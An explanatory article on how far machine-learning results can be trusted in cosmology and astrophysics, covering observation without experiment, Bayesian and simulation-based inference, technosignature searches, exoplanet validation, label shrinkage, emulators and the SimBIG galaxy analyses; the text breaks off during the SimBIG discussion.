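# Trusting machine-learning discoveries in sciences that cannot run experiments

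## Why some sciences cannot check a finding by experiment

Cosmology is the study of the universe as a whole, including what it contains, how it has expanded, and how its matter gathered into galaxies. Astrophysics is the study of the objects inside it, such as stars, galaxies and black holes. Researchers in both fields depend on light and a few other signals from places nobody can visit. They now use neural networks, programs that people train on examples instead of writing out the rules, for part of the analysis. Some of these networks produce measurements that no laboratory can confirm. Researchers faced this difficulty before they used neural networks, because they could not run experiments.

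### What an experiment supplies

A chemist who suspects that a powder speeds up a reaction can add the powder and watch what happens. Deliberately changing one thing in this way is called intervention. She can also run the same mixture without the powder, as a control, to rule out other causes such as a warm room. And she can repeat both runs to see how much her results vary by chance.

Cosmologists cannot change the universe's contents, compare it with a second universe, or start it again. *Philosophy of Cosmology* (2017), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the field "the historical science par excellence" because the object it studies is the only one of its kind. Cosmologists also have a single vantage point. A traveller who left the Earth at nearly the speed of light would still be inside the Milky Way after ten thousand years, with much the same view.

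Cosmologists can observe only one universe, but they can calculate how much uncertainty this causes. The cosmic microwave background, light left over from the hot early universe, is very slightly warmer in some directions than in others. Theory predicts only the average strength of these variations over all the universes that might have arisen. Astronomers sort the variations by angular size with a whole number *l*, which is higher for finer variations. At each *l* they have only 2*l* + 1 independent numbers to average, as *Cosmology* (2015) explains. *Cosmological Inflation and the Quantum Measurement Problem* (2012) gives the remaining uncertainty, called cosmic variance, as a fraction √(2/(2*l* + 1)) of the predicted strength, which is about 3% at *l* = 1,000 and 63% at *l* = 2.

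The measured ripples at *l* = 2 are oddly weak, which *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025) lists as an open puzzle. They may be a fluke of our one sky, or a sign that the theory is missing something. A better satellite would not help much, since it would measure the same five numbers again.

Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the method under test. Someone who trains a network to tell cats from dogs has it because people have looked at the pictures. Someone who tests a thermometer can use melting ice, whose temperature is known. Nobody has ground truth for the amount of matter in the universe, because every existing value comes from an analysis with its own assumptions, and no experiment can decide between the values. Researchers do have ground truth for simulated universes, where they chose the amount of matter themselves. Many of their checks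 rely on these simulations, and are only as reliable as the simulations are close to the real universe.

### Hacking's argument and Anderl's reply

In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a test for when scientists should believe in things they cannot see. According to *Extragalactic Reality Revisited* (Allzén, 2023), the test requires that scientists be able to manipulate a thing in order to study something else; experimenting on the thing itself is not enough. Electrons pass this test, even if the current theory of them turns out to be wrong, because physicists build devices that use them. Quasars, the bright cores of distant galaxies, do not pass, so in *Extragalactic Reality* Hacking (1989) argued for antirealism in astrophysics. This is roughly the view that astronomers may believe their models fit the observations but are not justified in believing in the objects the models describe.

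Hacking's main case was gravitational lensing, the bending of light by mass that lies between a source and the observer. If space were full of lenses too small to detect, nobody could tell a bright object from a dim one that had been magnified. Hacking recalled a 1965 suggestion that quasars were a known type of active galaxy magnified in this way. An experimenter with the same worry would remove the lens and look again. Hacking added that astrophysicists keep many models that fit the data but contradict one another, and that astronomers have never moved from observing to experimenting, despite their new instruments.

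Anderl (2015), in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science*, collects the answers. Small lenses turned out to be detectable, because they make a background source brighten and fade over time in a way that theorists can predict. The complaint about models, if it worked, would undermine most of modern science along with astrophysics. And astronomers do use distant objects as tools, as the philosopher Dudley Shapere pointed out. For instance, they use lensing to find dark matter, the unseen material that outweighs ordinary matter about five to one. This last answer seems the weakest, because it relies on a looser version of Hacking's test, under which using a lens counts even though astronomers cannot move it. The answer about small lenses is better, but it shows only that observers resolved one ambiguity, not that they will resolve the next.

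For checking a finding, whether quasars are "real" matters less than whether experimenters have more ways to rule out rival explanations. Anderl also discusses this question and describes how astronomers work without experiments.

Astronomers reason about single events as historians or detectives do. Light from a gas cloud may contain spectral lines, narrow bands of colour that molecules emit, and sometimes these lines are unusually broad. A shock wave from an exploded star could broaden them, but so could several clouds moving at different speeds. If the lines also show that the gas is highly excited, a shock would explain both facts, while moving clouds would leave the excitation unexplained. The shock hypothesis also predicts further lines that astronomers can look for. The philosopher Carol Cleland holds that past events leave so many traces that enough of them usually survive to identify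 the cause. Anderl doubts that this makes the past any easier to infer than an experimenter's results, and Cleland grants that the traces may be too small or scattered to read.

To study whole classes of objects, astronomers use what they call the "cosmic laboratory". The universe contains galaxies of every age, mass and surroundings, so astronomers can compare cases they could never have created. Such comparisons can provide very strong evidence. In nineteenth-century London, two companies supplied water to households that were otherwise alike, one from upstream on the Thames and one from the contaminated stretch inside the city, and John Snow showed that cholera deaths depended on the supplier. Anderl struggles to find an equally clean comparison in astronomy. Young galaxies differ from old ones in environment as well as age. Distant objects look fainter and more blurred than near ones,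 which biases the sample. Astronomers correct for these problems with statistics and simulations, but they cannot test the simulations by experiment either.

Cosmologists cannot compare universes as astronomers compare galaxies, because they can observe only one universe. The nearest substitute is to measure the same quantity by unrelated methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the density of ordinary matter. Cosmologists infer it from the deuterium that formed in the first few minutes, and again from the ripples in the microwave background, which date from hundreds of thousands of years later. The two values agree within their margins of error. This agreement is good evidence for the value, because a mistake in the nuclear physics and a mistake in processing the microwave map would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

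### Reasoning from one case

Statisticians have a vocabulary for drawing conclusions from a single body of data, and a bus stop is enough to explain it. A visitor to a strange town arrives at the stop at a random moment and waits between eight and nine minutes. How often do the buses run? The interval between buses is the *parameter*, the unknown number that she wants. She knows that the summer timetable has a bus every 10 minutes and the winter one a bus every 30, but not which is in force, so she gives each a probability of one half. That is her *prior*: the probability of the parameter values before the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data given a parameter value. A wait that ends in the ninth minute has a probability of 1 in 10 if the buses come every 10 minutes, and 1 in 30 if they come every 30. Bayes' rule combines the two:

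posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The products are 1/20 and 1/60, a ratio of three to one. So her *posterior*, the probability of the parameter values given the data, is 75% for the summer timetable and 25% for the winter one.

Real buses bunch together and get stuck in traffic, and with enough such complications nobody can write the likelihood as a formula. The visitor could still write a *simulator*, a program that takes an interval between buses, simulates their arrivals and returns a waiting time. If the simulated buses are punctual, 3,000 runs with each timetable will give about 300 waits that end in the ninth minute for summer and 100 for winter, which is again a ratio of three to one, this time found without a formula. Similarly, a cosmologist's simulator, or forward model, turns assumed parameters of the universe into synthetic data like those a telescope would record.

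### The matter density and the clustering amplitude

Two of those parameters come up often. One is the matter density, Ω_m ("Omega_m"), which is the density of all matter today, ordinary and dark, divided by the critical density, at which space is flat on large scales. It is about 0.3. *Cosmology using Strong Gravitational Lensing* (2024) puts ordinary matter at 4.9% of the total and dark matter at 26.1%. Nearly all the rest is dark energy, the unexplained component that speeds up the universe's expansion.

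The clustering amplitude, σ_8 ("sigma_8"), measures how strongly matter clumps. It is the typical difference between the mass in a randomly placed sphere, with a radius of about 38 million light-years, and the average mass in such spheres, expressed as a fraction of that average. Its value is about 0.8. *Cosmological Parameters* (Cortês, Lahav and Liddle, 2026) defines σ_8 in linear theory, a simplified calculation of how gravity amplifies small ripples. Because σ_8 exists only within a model, nobody could observe it directly, even with a perfect telescope.

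Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, estimated both parameters from six years of images covering about an eighth of the sky. They used the positions of 9 million galaxies and the shapes of 140 million others, which are distorted very slightly by the gravity of the matter in front of them. They found Ω_m = 0.333, give or take about 0.025. The distortion depends on both the amount of matter and how clumped it is. These are hard to separate in the data, so cosmologists quote a combination, S_8 = σ_8 √(Ω_m/0.3), which the survey measured as 0.789 ± 0.012. The microwave background gives a higher value. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, 2.6 standard deviations, about once in a hundred tries. When all the parameters are compared together, the gap shrinks to 1.8 standard deviations.

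### Three questions about any such result

If the gap between the values is more than chance, a critic has to question the analyses, because nobody can rerun the universe to see which value is right.

The computation behind a finding may be wrong. The visitor at the bus stop may have divided incorrectly, and a cosmologist's far longer program has more places for mistakes. A simulation also only approximates its own equations, because it solves them in small steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), even changing the compiler, the tool that translates code for the machine, can alter the output. To catch such errors, researchers run the analysis on simulated data for which they know the answer.

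A correct calculation can still give a wrong answer if the assumed model of the world is wrong, a problem statisticians call model misspecification. If the visitor waits 14 minutes, her calculation gives the winter timetable a probability of 100%. But perhaps it is summer and a bus broke down, which her model does not allow for. Rechecking the arithmetic will not reveal this, and neither will testing her method on simulated waits, because her simulator has no breakdowns. Cosmologists face this problem throughout their work. For example, the motions of galaxies point to dark matter if the accepted theory of gravity holds at that scale, and some physicists would rather change the theory. Only real data can expose a wrong model, preferably data from an independent kind of measurement.

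Analysts may bias a result by doubting their method only when they dislike the answer. An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes a survey of cosmology papers published between 1996 and 2008, whose results agreed with one another more closely than would be expected by chance. The article suggests that researchers tuned their results towards the accepted values, or that journals preferred papers that matched them. Overcautious error bars could produce the same pattern, so the survey does not prove bias. Abbott and colleagues took the usual precaution of blinding their analysis, which means hiding the result until the method is fixed.

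Each question needs its own check, because a program without bugs can still fit the wrong model. A team with the right model but a bug in its code may stop looking for the bug once the answer looks familiar. A team that blinds its analysis perfectly will still get a wrong number if its simulator is wrong.

### What machine learning changes

Neural networks make all three questions harder, beginning with the one about the model. In a conventional analysis, researchers reduce the data to a summary statistic, a smaller set of numbers. Abbott and colleagues reduced their galaxies to correlations between pairs of points on the sky. Such correlations describe a pattern completely only if its fluctuations are Gaussian, meaning random in the simplest, bell-curve sense, and Cortês and colleagues note that gravity makes them non-Gaussian as it pulls matter together. The correlations therefore miss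 information about filaments and voids. A network can recover some of it by using the whole map, which is much of its appeal. But much of the extra information is at small scales, where gas flows and exploding stars push matter around and simulations are least certain, so the network's more precise answer relies on a less reliable part of the model.

Researchers also usually train these networks on simulated universes, because nobody has a collection of real ones labelled with their correct parameters. A network can learn any regularity in the simulated maps, including software artifacts that are absent from the real sky. A network that learned these artifacts would still perform very well on new maps from the same simulator.

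A pair correlation has a definition, so a rival group can recompute it and a theorist can work out what it should be. A trained network is harder to check because it has millions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and when it errs there may be no faulty line of code to find. Analysts also make more choices with a network, including how large to make it, when to stop training and which of several trained copies to keep, and the familiar answer can influence any of them. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, recall that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed simulations as not real theory, and that the field has since learned to use them while keeping their limits in mind. They think astronomers may come to use AI in the same way, but leave open whether its opacity is of a new kind.

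They also ask when AI is an exploratory tool and when it is part of the evidence. If a network picks out an odd galaxy from an archive, an astronomer can check it with a telescope, but observing a single object can't check a network's estimate of the universe's matter density.

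## Sorting a claim by what could still test it

Many findings fall between the odd galaxy in an archive and the matter density of the universe. A critic can place a finding in this range by asking what evidence, gathered without the network, could still count for or against it. Astronomers can check a candidate signal by pointing a telescope at its source again. They cannot measure the mass of most candidate planets, so they accept many of them on a calculated probability. Other network outputs become inputs to later analyses, where an error may stay hidden until someone averages thousands of outputs. A few numbers come from all the available data at once, which leaves no fresh data of the same kind to check them.

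### Signals that astronomers can look for again

Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, looked for radio signals from extraterrestrial technology in 480 hours of recordings from the Green Bank Telescope in the United States. They wanted signals in a very narrow band of frequencies, which are easy to tell from natural radio sources, and ones that drift in frequency, as they would if the transmitter and the telescope were moving relative to each other. Phones, satellites and radar also emit narrow-band signals. Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations* that the best guess is that an alien signal would resemble a human one, but human signals are also the main contaminant.

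The telescope therefore alternated between the target star and other patches of sky, with three scans of each. A signal from the star should appear only in the scans of the star, while local interference usually appears in the others too. Ma and colleagues trained a network to recognise this pattern. They had no real alien signals to train it on, so they added artificial ones to real recordings.

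The network flagged 2.9 million signals in about 115 million overlapping snippets. The team discarded the frequencies with the most interference and kept only signals that scored above 90%, which left 20,515. They inspected these by eye and kept eight, from five stars between 30 and 90 light-years away. Two earlier searches with conventional software had covered the same stars and found nothing similar.

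The eight signals date from 2016. On 21 May 2022 the team observed the five stars again with the same set-up, ran the same network, and inspected all 72 events it returned, none of which resembled the eight. Finding similar signals again would have been strong evidence for a source at one of the stars, but their absence is weaker evidence against one, because a transmitter can be switched off. Ma and colleagues conclude only that the signals do not persist, and leave their nature open. Interference seems by far the most likely explanation, since most of the other 20,000 signals that passed the same filter looked like interference.

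None of this required anyone to understand the network. Its false alarms took up the team's time, but observing again could expose them. Re-observation does not reveal the signals the network misses, because astronomers re-observe only what it has flagged. In tests on artificial signals, the network recognised only about 35% of those with the fastest drift, and the team did not test it on signals that come and go during an observation.

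### Planets accepted on a probability

The Kepler space telescope watched nearly 200,000 stars for four years, looking for transits, the small dips in brightness when a planet passes in front of its star. Two stars that eclipse each other can produce a similar dip, especially if they lie in the background and their light blends with the target star's. Astronomers usually *confirm* a planet by measuring radial velocity, the star's motion towards and away from the Earth as the planet tugs on it. This gives them the planet's mass. *Validation of HD 183579b using archival radial velocities* (2021) calls such measurements the "gold standard".

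Most of Kepler's candidates orbit stars too faint for this. Astronomers instead *validate* many of them, which means calculating the probability that something other than a planet caused the dip and accepting the planet if that probability is below a threshold, usually 1%. Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016) validated 1,284 planets at once in *False positive probabilities for all Kepler Objects of Interest*, using a program called vespa that compares each dip with those expected from various arrangements of stars. Even if every probability is right, a list that long could be expected to include up to 13 false positives, and nobody could say which they were.

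Unlike vespa, later validation methods used machine-learning classifiers, trained on signals that astronomers had already sorted into planets and false positives. Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas (2020), in *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning*, required four different classifiers each to give a candidate a probability above 99%. Of the 83 new candidates that passed, they validated only the 50 for which vespa's result agreed. Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2021) validated 301 more with *ExoMiner*, a neural network that takes in the diagnostic tests human experts use. At a setting where 99% of the signals it accepted were real planets, ExoMiner found 93.6% of the planets in the test data, compared with 76.3% for the best earlier classifier. *Multiplicity Boost Of Transit Signal Classifiers* (2023) validated another 69 planets. The 99% threshold is only a convention, and *Identifying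 Exoplanets with Deep Learning* (2025) describes three planets as newly validated at probabilities "above 0.93".

A score of 99% is reliable only if the candidate resembles the training examples and the labels on those examples are right. Armstrong and colleagues have doubts about both. Many of their training planets came from vespa, so their classifiers may repeat its mistakes. Some impostors are hard to recognise and therefore rare among the training examples. The main classifier gave three known brown dwarfs, objects between planets and stars in mass, an average 91% probability of being planets, which is below the threshold but still high.

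The same classifier dismissed 399 candidates that vespa's probabilities would have validated. The Kepler catalogue lists 375 of them as false positives. This favours the classifier, but by less than it seems, because the classifier was trained on labels from the same catalogue. Armstrong and colleagues advise against validating planets with any single method.

Shporer, Zhou and colleagues (2017) show what confirmation would add. In *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars*, they measured radial velocities for three supposed planets from K2, Kepler's second mission. An earlier team, working without machine learning, had put the probability of a false positive at about 1 in 1,000 for two of them and 1 in 10,000 for the third. The measured masses were between 9% and 16% of the Sun's, so all three were small stars. In two cases the earlier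 team had underestimated the size of the host star by 20%, and therefore the size of its companion. But a transit reveals only size, and the smallest stars are about as big as giant planets.

The odds of 1 in 10,000 therefore depended on inputs and assumptions that the calculation could not check. *60 Validated Planets from K2 Campaigns 5-8* (2018) responded to such cases by validating nothing larger than ten times the Earth's radius. That limit helps with small stars mistaken for giant planets, but not with other errors. In 2023 *Characterization of low-mass companions to Kepler objects of interest observed with APOGEE-N* reported that spectra showed eight more systems listed as confirmed planets to be false positives. All of these corrections needed a new measurement of the star, which for the faintest stars will have to wait for better instruments.

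### Labels and emulators in later analyses

Astronomers also use networks to produce catalogues for other researchers, for instance of the ages of millions of stars. Hogg and Villar (2024) argue in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* that this can go badly wrong even when the network works as intended.

Hogg and Villar start from what counts as success. In machine learning, a model is good if it predicts held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training. Two networks with quite different internal numbers are equally good if their predictions match. Natural scientists mostly care about what lies behind the data, such as forces, histories and the contents of the universe. Hogg and Villar suggest that the discovery that the universe expands would have mattered little if Hubble and Humason had presented it as a network that predicted the velocities of galaxies they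 had not yet measured. Ptolemy's model predicted the planets' positions as well as Kepler's ellipses did, but astronomers preferred the ellipses because they fitted with other ideas about the Sun and gravity.

Machine learning suits the parts of a project that must work but that nobody needs to understand. For example, a map of the cosmic microwave background also contains emission from the Milky Way, which cosmologists want to remove but don't need to explain. Hogg and Villar recommend very flexible models for such nuisances, including foregrounds such as this emission and the quirks of instruments. If even a very flexible model cannot fit a signal as foreground, the case that the signal is real is stronger. But such a model may also fit a faint real signal as foreground, so the method protects against false discoveries better than against missed ones.

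Labels are where they see trouble. Suppose that the stars in a galaxy have an average age of 6 billion years, with a standard deviation of 2 billion, and that a star's spectrum indicates its age with an error of 2 billion. A network trained on a fair sample of these stars will learn not to trust the spectrum completely. Because the spread of the ages and the error of the spectrum are equal, the best prediction lies halfway between the age the spectrum suggests and the average of the training stars:

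predicted age = 6 + ½ × (age from spectrum − 6)

For a single star, no other rule based on the spectrum has a smaller typical error. The held-out test also looks fine, because the stars that the network labels 7.5 have an average true age of 7.5.

An astronomer now wants to know the average age of the stars near the galaxy's centre, which is in fact 9 billion years. Errors in the spectra cancel out over many stars, so the average age estimated from the spectra is also 9 billion, but the network's labels average 6 + ½ × 3 = 7.5 billion. At the outer edge, where the true average is 3 billion, the labels average 4.5 billion. The catalogue therefore shows half the real age difference between centre and edge, 3 billion years instead of 6 billion.

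Using more stars makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the true ages near the centre have a standard deviation of 1 billion years, 10,000 labelled stars give an average of 7.5 billion years with a statistical error of about 0.01 billion. An astronomer who used only 100 central stars from the training set, with ages measured to within 1 billion years, would get about 9 billion years, give or take 0.14 billion.

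In Bayesian terms, each label already includes the training set's average as a prior, so averaging 10,000 labels counts that prior 10,000 times. Hogg and Villar therefore want researchers to combine likelihoods, which contain only the information from each star's own data. In this example, researchers could also undo the shrinkage by doubling each label's distance from 6. With a real network, the shrinkage differs from star to star, and Hogg and Villar think there are usually too few held-out examples to measure it well.

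They demonstrated the problem with simulated stars whose ages depended on their distance from the galaxy's centre. They trained a network on 4,096 stars and used it to label 100,000 more from the same population. The network's labels gave a relation between age and distance that was wrong by 30 standard deviations at the edges, while the training stars alone gave the right relation, though less precisely. In this situation, they advise using the training set and ignoring the network's labels.

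The other use that worries them is the *emulator*, a network trained to reproduce the output of a slow simulation with far less computation. Emulators amplify confirmation bias. They imagine two cosmology experiments that rely on emulators, one that finds the expected values and one that finds something very surprising about neutrinos. A slight fault in the emulator could explain the surprise, so someone will spend the computing time to redo that analysis with full simulations. Nobody will do the same for the expected result, although the same fault could have produced it.

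One objection is that simulations have always taken too much computing to repeat. Hogg and Villar reply that using an emulator makes rechecking take far more computing relative to the original analysis, and also makes it more necessary, because an emulator does not exactly reproduce the simulation. Their conclusion that a field intending to recheck everything should never use emulators seems too strong. Before seeing its result, a team can commit to running a few full simulations near whatever values it finds. This takes much less computing than a complete reanalysis and applies the same check to welcome and unwelcome results. Such spot checks would miss some faults, as Hogg and Villar say of any finite set of tests, but they would remove much of the asymmetry.

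Both labels and emulators can be checked against independent evidence. Astronomers can measure a random sample of stars properly, and cosmologists can run the real simulation. They have to check the quantity that the later analysis uses, which for the stars in the example was an average by region.

### A parameter measured once

Abbott and colleagues used the whole survey to estimate the matter density from 140 million galaxy shapes. A network trained on simulated universes could make a similar estimate from the same maps, but there would be no second sky to test it on.

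Larger surveys will help less than one might expect. *Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science* notes that cosmologists expect systematic errors to outweigh statistical ones in data from the next generation of telescopes. A systematic error affects all the galaxies in the same way, so observing more of them does not reduce it.

Repeating an estimate on new data doesn't test the assumptions that every repetition shares. Meskhidze's *Beyond Classification and Prediction* describes a team that trained a network on many simulated universes and then used it to estimate the cosmological parameters from a single galaxy. Since all galaxies share one universe, the team could check whether other galaxies give the same estimate. Agreement among a thousand galaxies would rule out a fluke, but not a mistake in how the simulations form galaxies, because the mistake could affect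 all thousand estimates.

The best independent evidence available comes from other kinds of measurement, such as the microwave background. But each depends on its own assumptions, and where two of them disagree, as they do mildly over how strongly matter clumps, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. A less precise measurement can also reveal only large errors. If a network reported the matter density to within 0.01 but was wrong by 0.02, its answer would still be compatible with Abbott and colleagues' value, which is uncertain by about 0.025.

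### When it matters that a network is opaque

Philosophers call a neural network *opaque* because people can read every number in it and still not know what rule it uses to get from input to output. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity does no harm in much of science. The argument relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it.

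One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three measurements that most affected its predictions, conjectured a formula, found counterexamples by computer, corrected the formula and proved the result. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how they arrived at the idea.

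In Duede's other case, a neural network was far better than the existing theory at predicting where aftershocks would strike. It scored 0.85 and the theory scored 0.583, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Researchers then found that three known physical quantities, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists can judge a theory built on those quantities by its physics and its own predictions, without relying on the network.

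Duede thinks opacity is a real problem when the network's output is itself the finding. Good performance on held-out data is some reason for confidence, but in most disciplines it isn't enough to justify a claim. The radio search clearly avoids this problem, because its network's output is not itself the finding. For planets, it depends on how astronomers use the score. A probability of 99.5% is a good reason to book telescope time, but using it as the sole reason to add a planet to a catalogue requires much more justification.

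*Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* (Meskhidze, 2021) defends a use of machine learning that Duede's distinction does not obviously cover. Cosmologists justify some results partly with an emulator, which contains no physics. Meskhidze argues that scientists may ignore a mechanism when they already know what matters in it. The physics is in the simulations, and the emulator only fills in the gaps between them, so anyone who doubts one of its values can run the simulation. One emulator used 37 simulations to cover the possible values of five cosmological parameters, and on ten test models it reproduced the clustering of matter to within 1%.

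Hogg and Villar would answer that people run the check only when they dislike the value. This is compatible with Meskhidze's point that cosmologists can run it, since Hogg and Villar are describing what people are likely to do. Meskhidze also accepts that the worry about black boxes is justified when a network answers causal questions and is not backed by a simulation.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that an opaque model can still provide understanding. She thinks a lack of evidence linking the model to the thing it describes is what undermines understanding. Doctors know that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles has such a link. In the later chapter, Meskhidze replies that this kind of link is not enough. Astronomers know that a transit is related to a planet, but a particular network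 may have learned some accidental feature of the images instead.

A matter density that comes straight from a network does poorly by Duede's standard, because the number is itself the finding and there is no proof or follow-up observation to check it. It does somewhat better by Meskhidze's, because researchers can make new simulated maps with a known matter density and see whether the network recovers the value, though this only compares the network with the simulator. Meskhidze defends emulators on the grounds that they are as good as the simulations they stand in for, which means that they also share the simulations' flaws. She notes that the simulations in her examples leave out the gas physics that matters on small scales.

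With Duede's remedy, a network whose reasoning people can follow, a cosmologist would still not know whether real gas behaves like simulated gas. But she would know which features of the map the answer depended on, and could leave out those the simulator is most likely to get wrong. With an opaque network, she cannot easily tell which features the answer depends on, so if she doubts one part of the simulation, she has to doubt the whole result.

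## Measuring the universe with simulations and neural networks

Like the visitor at the bus stop, a cosmologist who wants to estimate the matter density from a map of the sky can simulate data for any parameter values but can't write down the likelihood. The visitor counted the simulated waits that ended in the ninth minute, as hers did. Counting exact matches does not work for a map, because no simulated map will ever match the real one in every number. The lensing maps that Jeffrey, Whiteway and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* contain about ten million numbers.

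She could settle for near matches, an older method called approximate Bayesian computation. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) describe its drawbacks in *Simulation-Based Inference*. If she insists on a close match, she throws away almost all her simulations, and if she accepts a loose one, her posterior is inaccurate. She also has to decide what counts as close when comparing two maps. Newer methods avoid this by training a neural network on all the simulations. Both the old and new methods are forms of *simulation-based inference*, which means estimating parameters by learning from simulated data when nobody can write down or compute the likelihood.

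### Training a network to output the posterior

In *neural posterior estimation*, the network outputs the posterior directly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a set of parameter values, θ, at random from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with those values to produce synthetic data.
3. Compress the data to a summary statistic, s, which may be only a few numbers. Repeat steps 1 to 3 thousands of times.
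4. Train a network that takes in s and outputs a probability distribution over the parameters, written q(θ|s).
5. Compress the real data in the same way and feed them to the trained network. Its output is the estimated posterior.

Training consists of adjusting the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = average over all simulations of −log q(θ_i|s_i)

Here θ_i is the set of values that went into simulation i, and s_i is the summary that came out. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the values that produced each simulation.

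Nobody shows the network a correct posterior, because nobody has one. The bus stop shows why the network can find it anyway. Of the simulated waits that ended in the ninth minute, 75% came from the summer timetable and 25% from the winter one. Suppose that the network, given such a wait, assigns the summer timetable a probability q. Its average loss on these runs is

−0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q)

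With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 for q = 0.5 and 0.65 for q = 0.9. The lowest possible value, 0.56, is at q = 0.75, the posterior the visitor worked out from Bayes' rule. A more confident network does slightly better on the summer runs and much worse on the winter ones.

The general proof is short. Take all the simulations that gave a particular summary s. Because the parameters came from the prior, the values behind these simulations follow the true posterior, p(θ|s). The average loss over them splits into two parts:

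average of −log q = average of −log p + average of log(p/q)

The network does not affect the average of −log p. The average of log(p/q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much q differs from p, and it is never negative. This follows because log u is at most u − 1 for any positive u, so the average of log(q/p) is at most the average of q/p, minus 1. Averaging q/p over p adds up all the probability in q, which is 1, so the bound is zero. The divergence is zero only if q and p are the same, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs the true posterior.

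This result assumes unlimited simulations and a network flexible enough to represent any posterior. With limited simulations, a network can memorise the examples and become overconfident. Researchers therefore hold some simulations back and stop training when the loss on those no longer falls. The "true posterior" is also true only for data that come from the simulator, because the loss does not depend on the real sky.

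### A case that can be solved by hand

Suppose that θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the measurement x is θ plus noise of variance 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−(x − θ)²/2) ∝ exp(−(θ − x/2)²)

This is a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. A measurement of x = 2 therefore gives θ = 1 ± 0.71.

Now suppose that a network has to find this from simulations. It outputs a normal distribution with mean *a* times x and variance *v*, and training has to find *a* and *v*. Over many simulations, its average loss is

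½ log(2πv) + [(1 − a)² + a²]/(2v)

The term in square brackets is the average squared error of the network's guess. Its minimum is ½, at a = ½, where the best value of *v* is also ½ and the loss is 1.07. With the same mean, halving the variance would raise the loss to 1.23, and doubling it would raise the loss to 1.17. Training thus discourages error bars that are too wide or too narrow, even though nobody specifies the correct width.

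The answer x/2 lies halfway between the measurement and the prior's average, as the predicted ages did in Hogg and Villar's argument about stars. This shrinkage is harmless here because the prior is used only once.

Many posteriors are not bell curves. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a ball thrown with a fixed force and an unknown tailwind. If it lands 13 metres away, the thrower probably chose a low angle or a high one, not one in between. A network that could only output a bell curve might centre it on the least likely angles.

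A *normalizing flow* is a network that can output more complicated shapes. It starts with a bell curve over a variable z and passes it through a chain of reversible transformations, which depend on the summary s. Because every step is reversible, the density of the result can be calculated exactly:

q(θ|s) = (bell-curve density at z) × |dz/dθ|

Here z is the starting point that the chain carries to θ. The factor |dz/dθ| accounts for stretching, since spreading the same probability over a wider range lowers its density. With several parameters, a determinant replaces this factor. In the example with normal noise, the flow is θ = x/2 + 0.71z, which squeezes the bell curve and shifts it. For the ball, the chain must stretch the middle of the bell curve so much that hardly any probability is left between the two peaks.

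### SimBIG's synthetic galaxy surveys

Most of the work in measuring the universe goes into building the simulator. In *SIMBIG*, Hahn, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) built one to analyse 109,636 galaxies from BOSS, a survey that measured galaxies' positions in three dimensions. Their simulator produces synthetic galaxy catalogues in four stages.

The method starts with simulations of gravity, each following about a billion particles of dark matter in a cube nearly 5 billion light-years across, from soon after the Big Bang to about 5 billion years ago. The team used 2,000 simulations from an existing collection, each with different values of five cosmological parameters: the matter density, the clustering amplitude, the density of ordinary matter, the present expansion rate, and a number describing how the strength of the initial ripples varied with their size.

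A second program then searches the particles for halos, which are clumps of dark matter held together by their own gravity. Galaxies form inside halos, but these simulations have no gas or stars. So in the third stage, the team uses a statistical recipe to place galaxies in the halos, based on properties such as a halo's mass and how concentrated it is. The recipe has nine adjustable parameters, and the team applies it to each simulation with ten random settings of them, producing 20,000 catalogues.

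Finally, the team adds the survey's imperfections. They cut the cube to the shape of the region BOSS observed and remove areas hidden by bright stars. BOSS collected each galaxy's light through an optical fibre, and two fibres could not sit very close together, so it missed some galaxies with near neighbours. The simulator imitates this by deleting one galaxy from 60% of the pairs that are closer than about a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width.

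In this first analysis, the team gave the network a summary statistic instead of whole catalogues, which they could in principle have used. The simulator isn't accurate at all scales, and a summary statistic let them leave out the scales they did not trust. They chose the *power spectrum*, which measures the strength of clustering at each scale and contains the same kind of information as correlations between pairs of points. Conventional analyses use it too, but only on large scales, where an approximate theory of gravity's effects still works. By including smaller scales, Hahn and colleagues measured the clustering amplitude 27% more precisely than a conventional analysis, which would have needed a sample about 60% larger to match them.

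### Replacing the power spectrum with an image network

In *SIMBIG*, Lemos, Parker and colleagues (2023) went further and used the galaxies' full distribution. They divided the surveyed region into about a million cells, each some 50 million light-years wide, and counted the galaxies in each. They then trained a convolutional network, a kind widely used to recognise images, to predict the five cosmological parameters from this three-dimensional grid of counts. They used the predictions only as a summary statistic, from which a separate set of normalizing flows produced the posterior.

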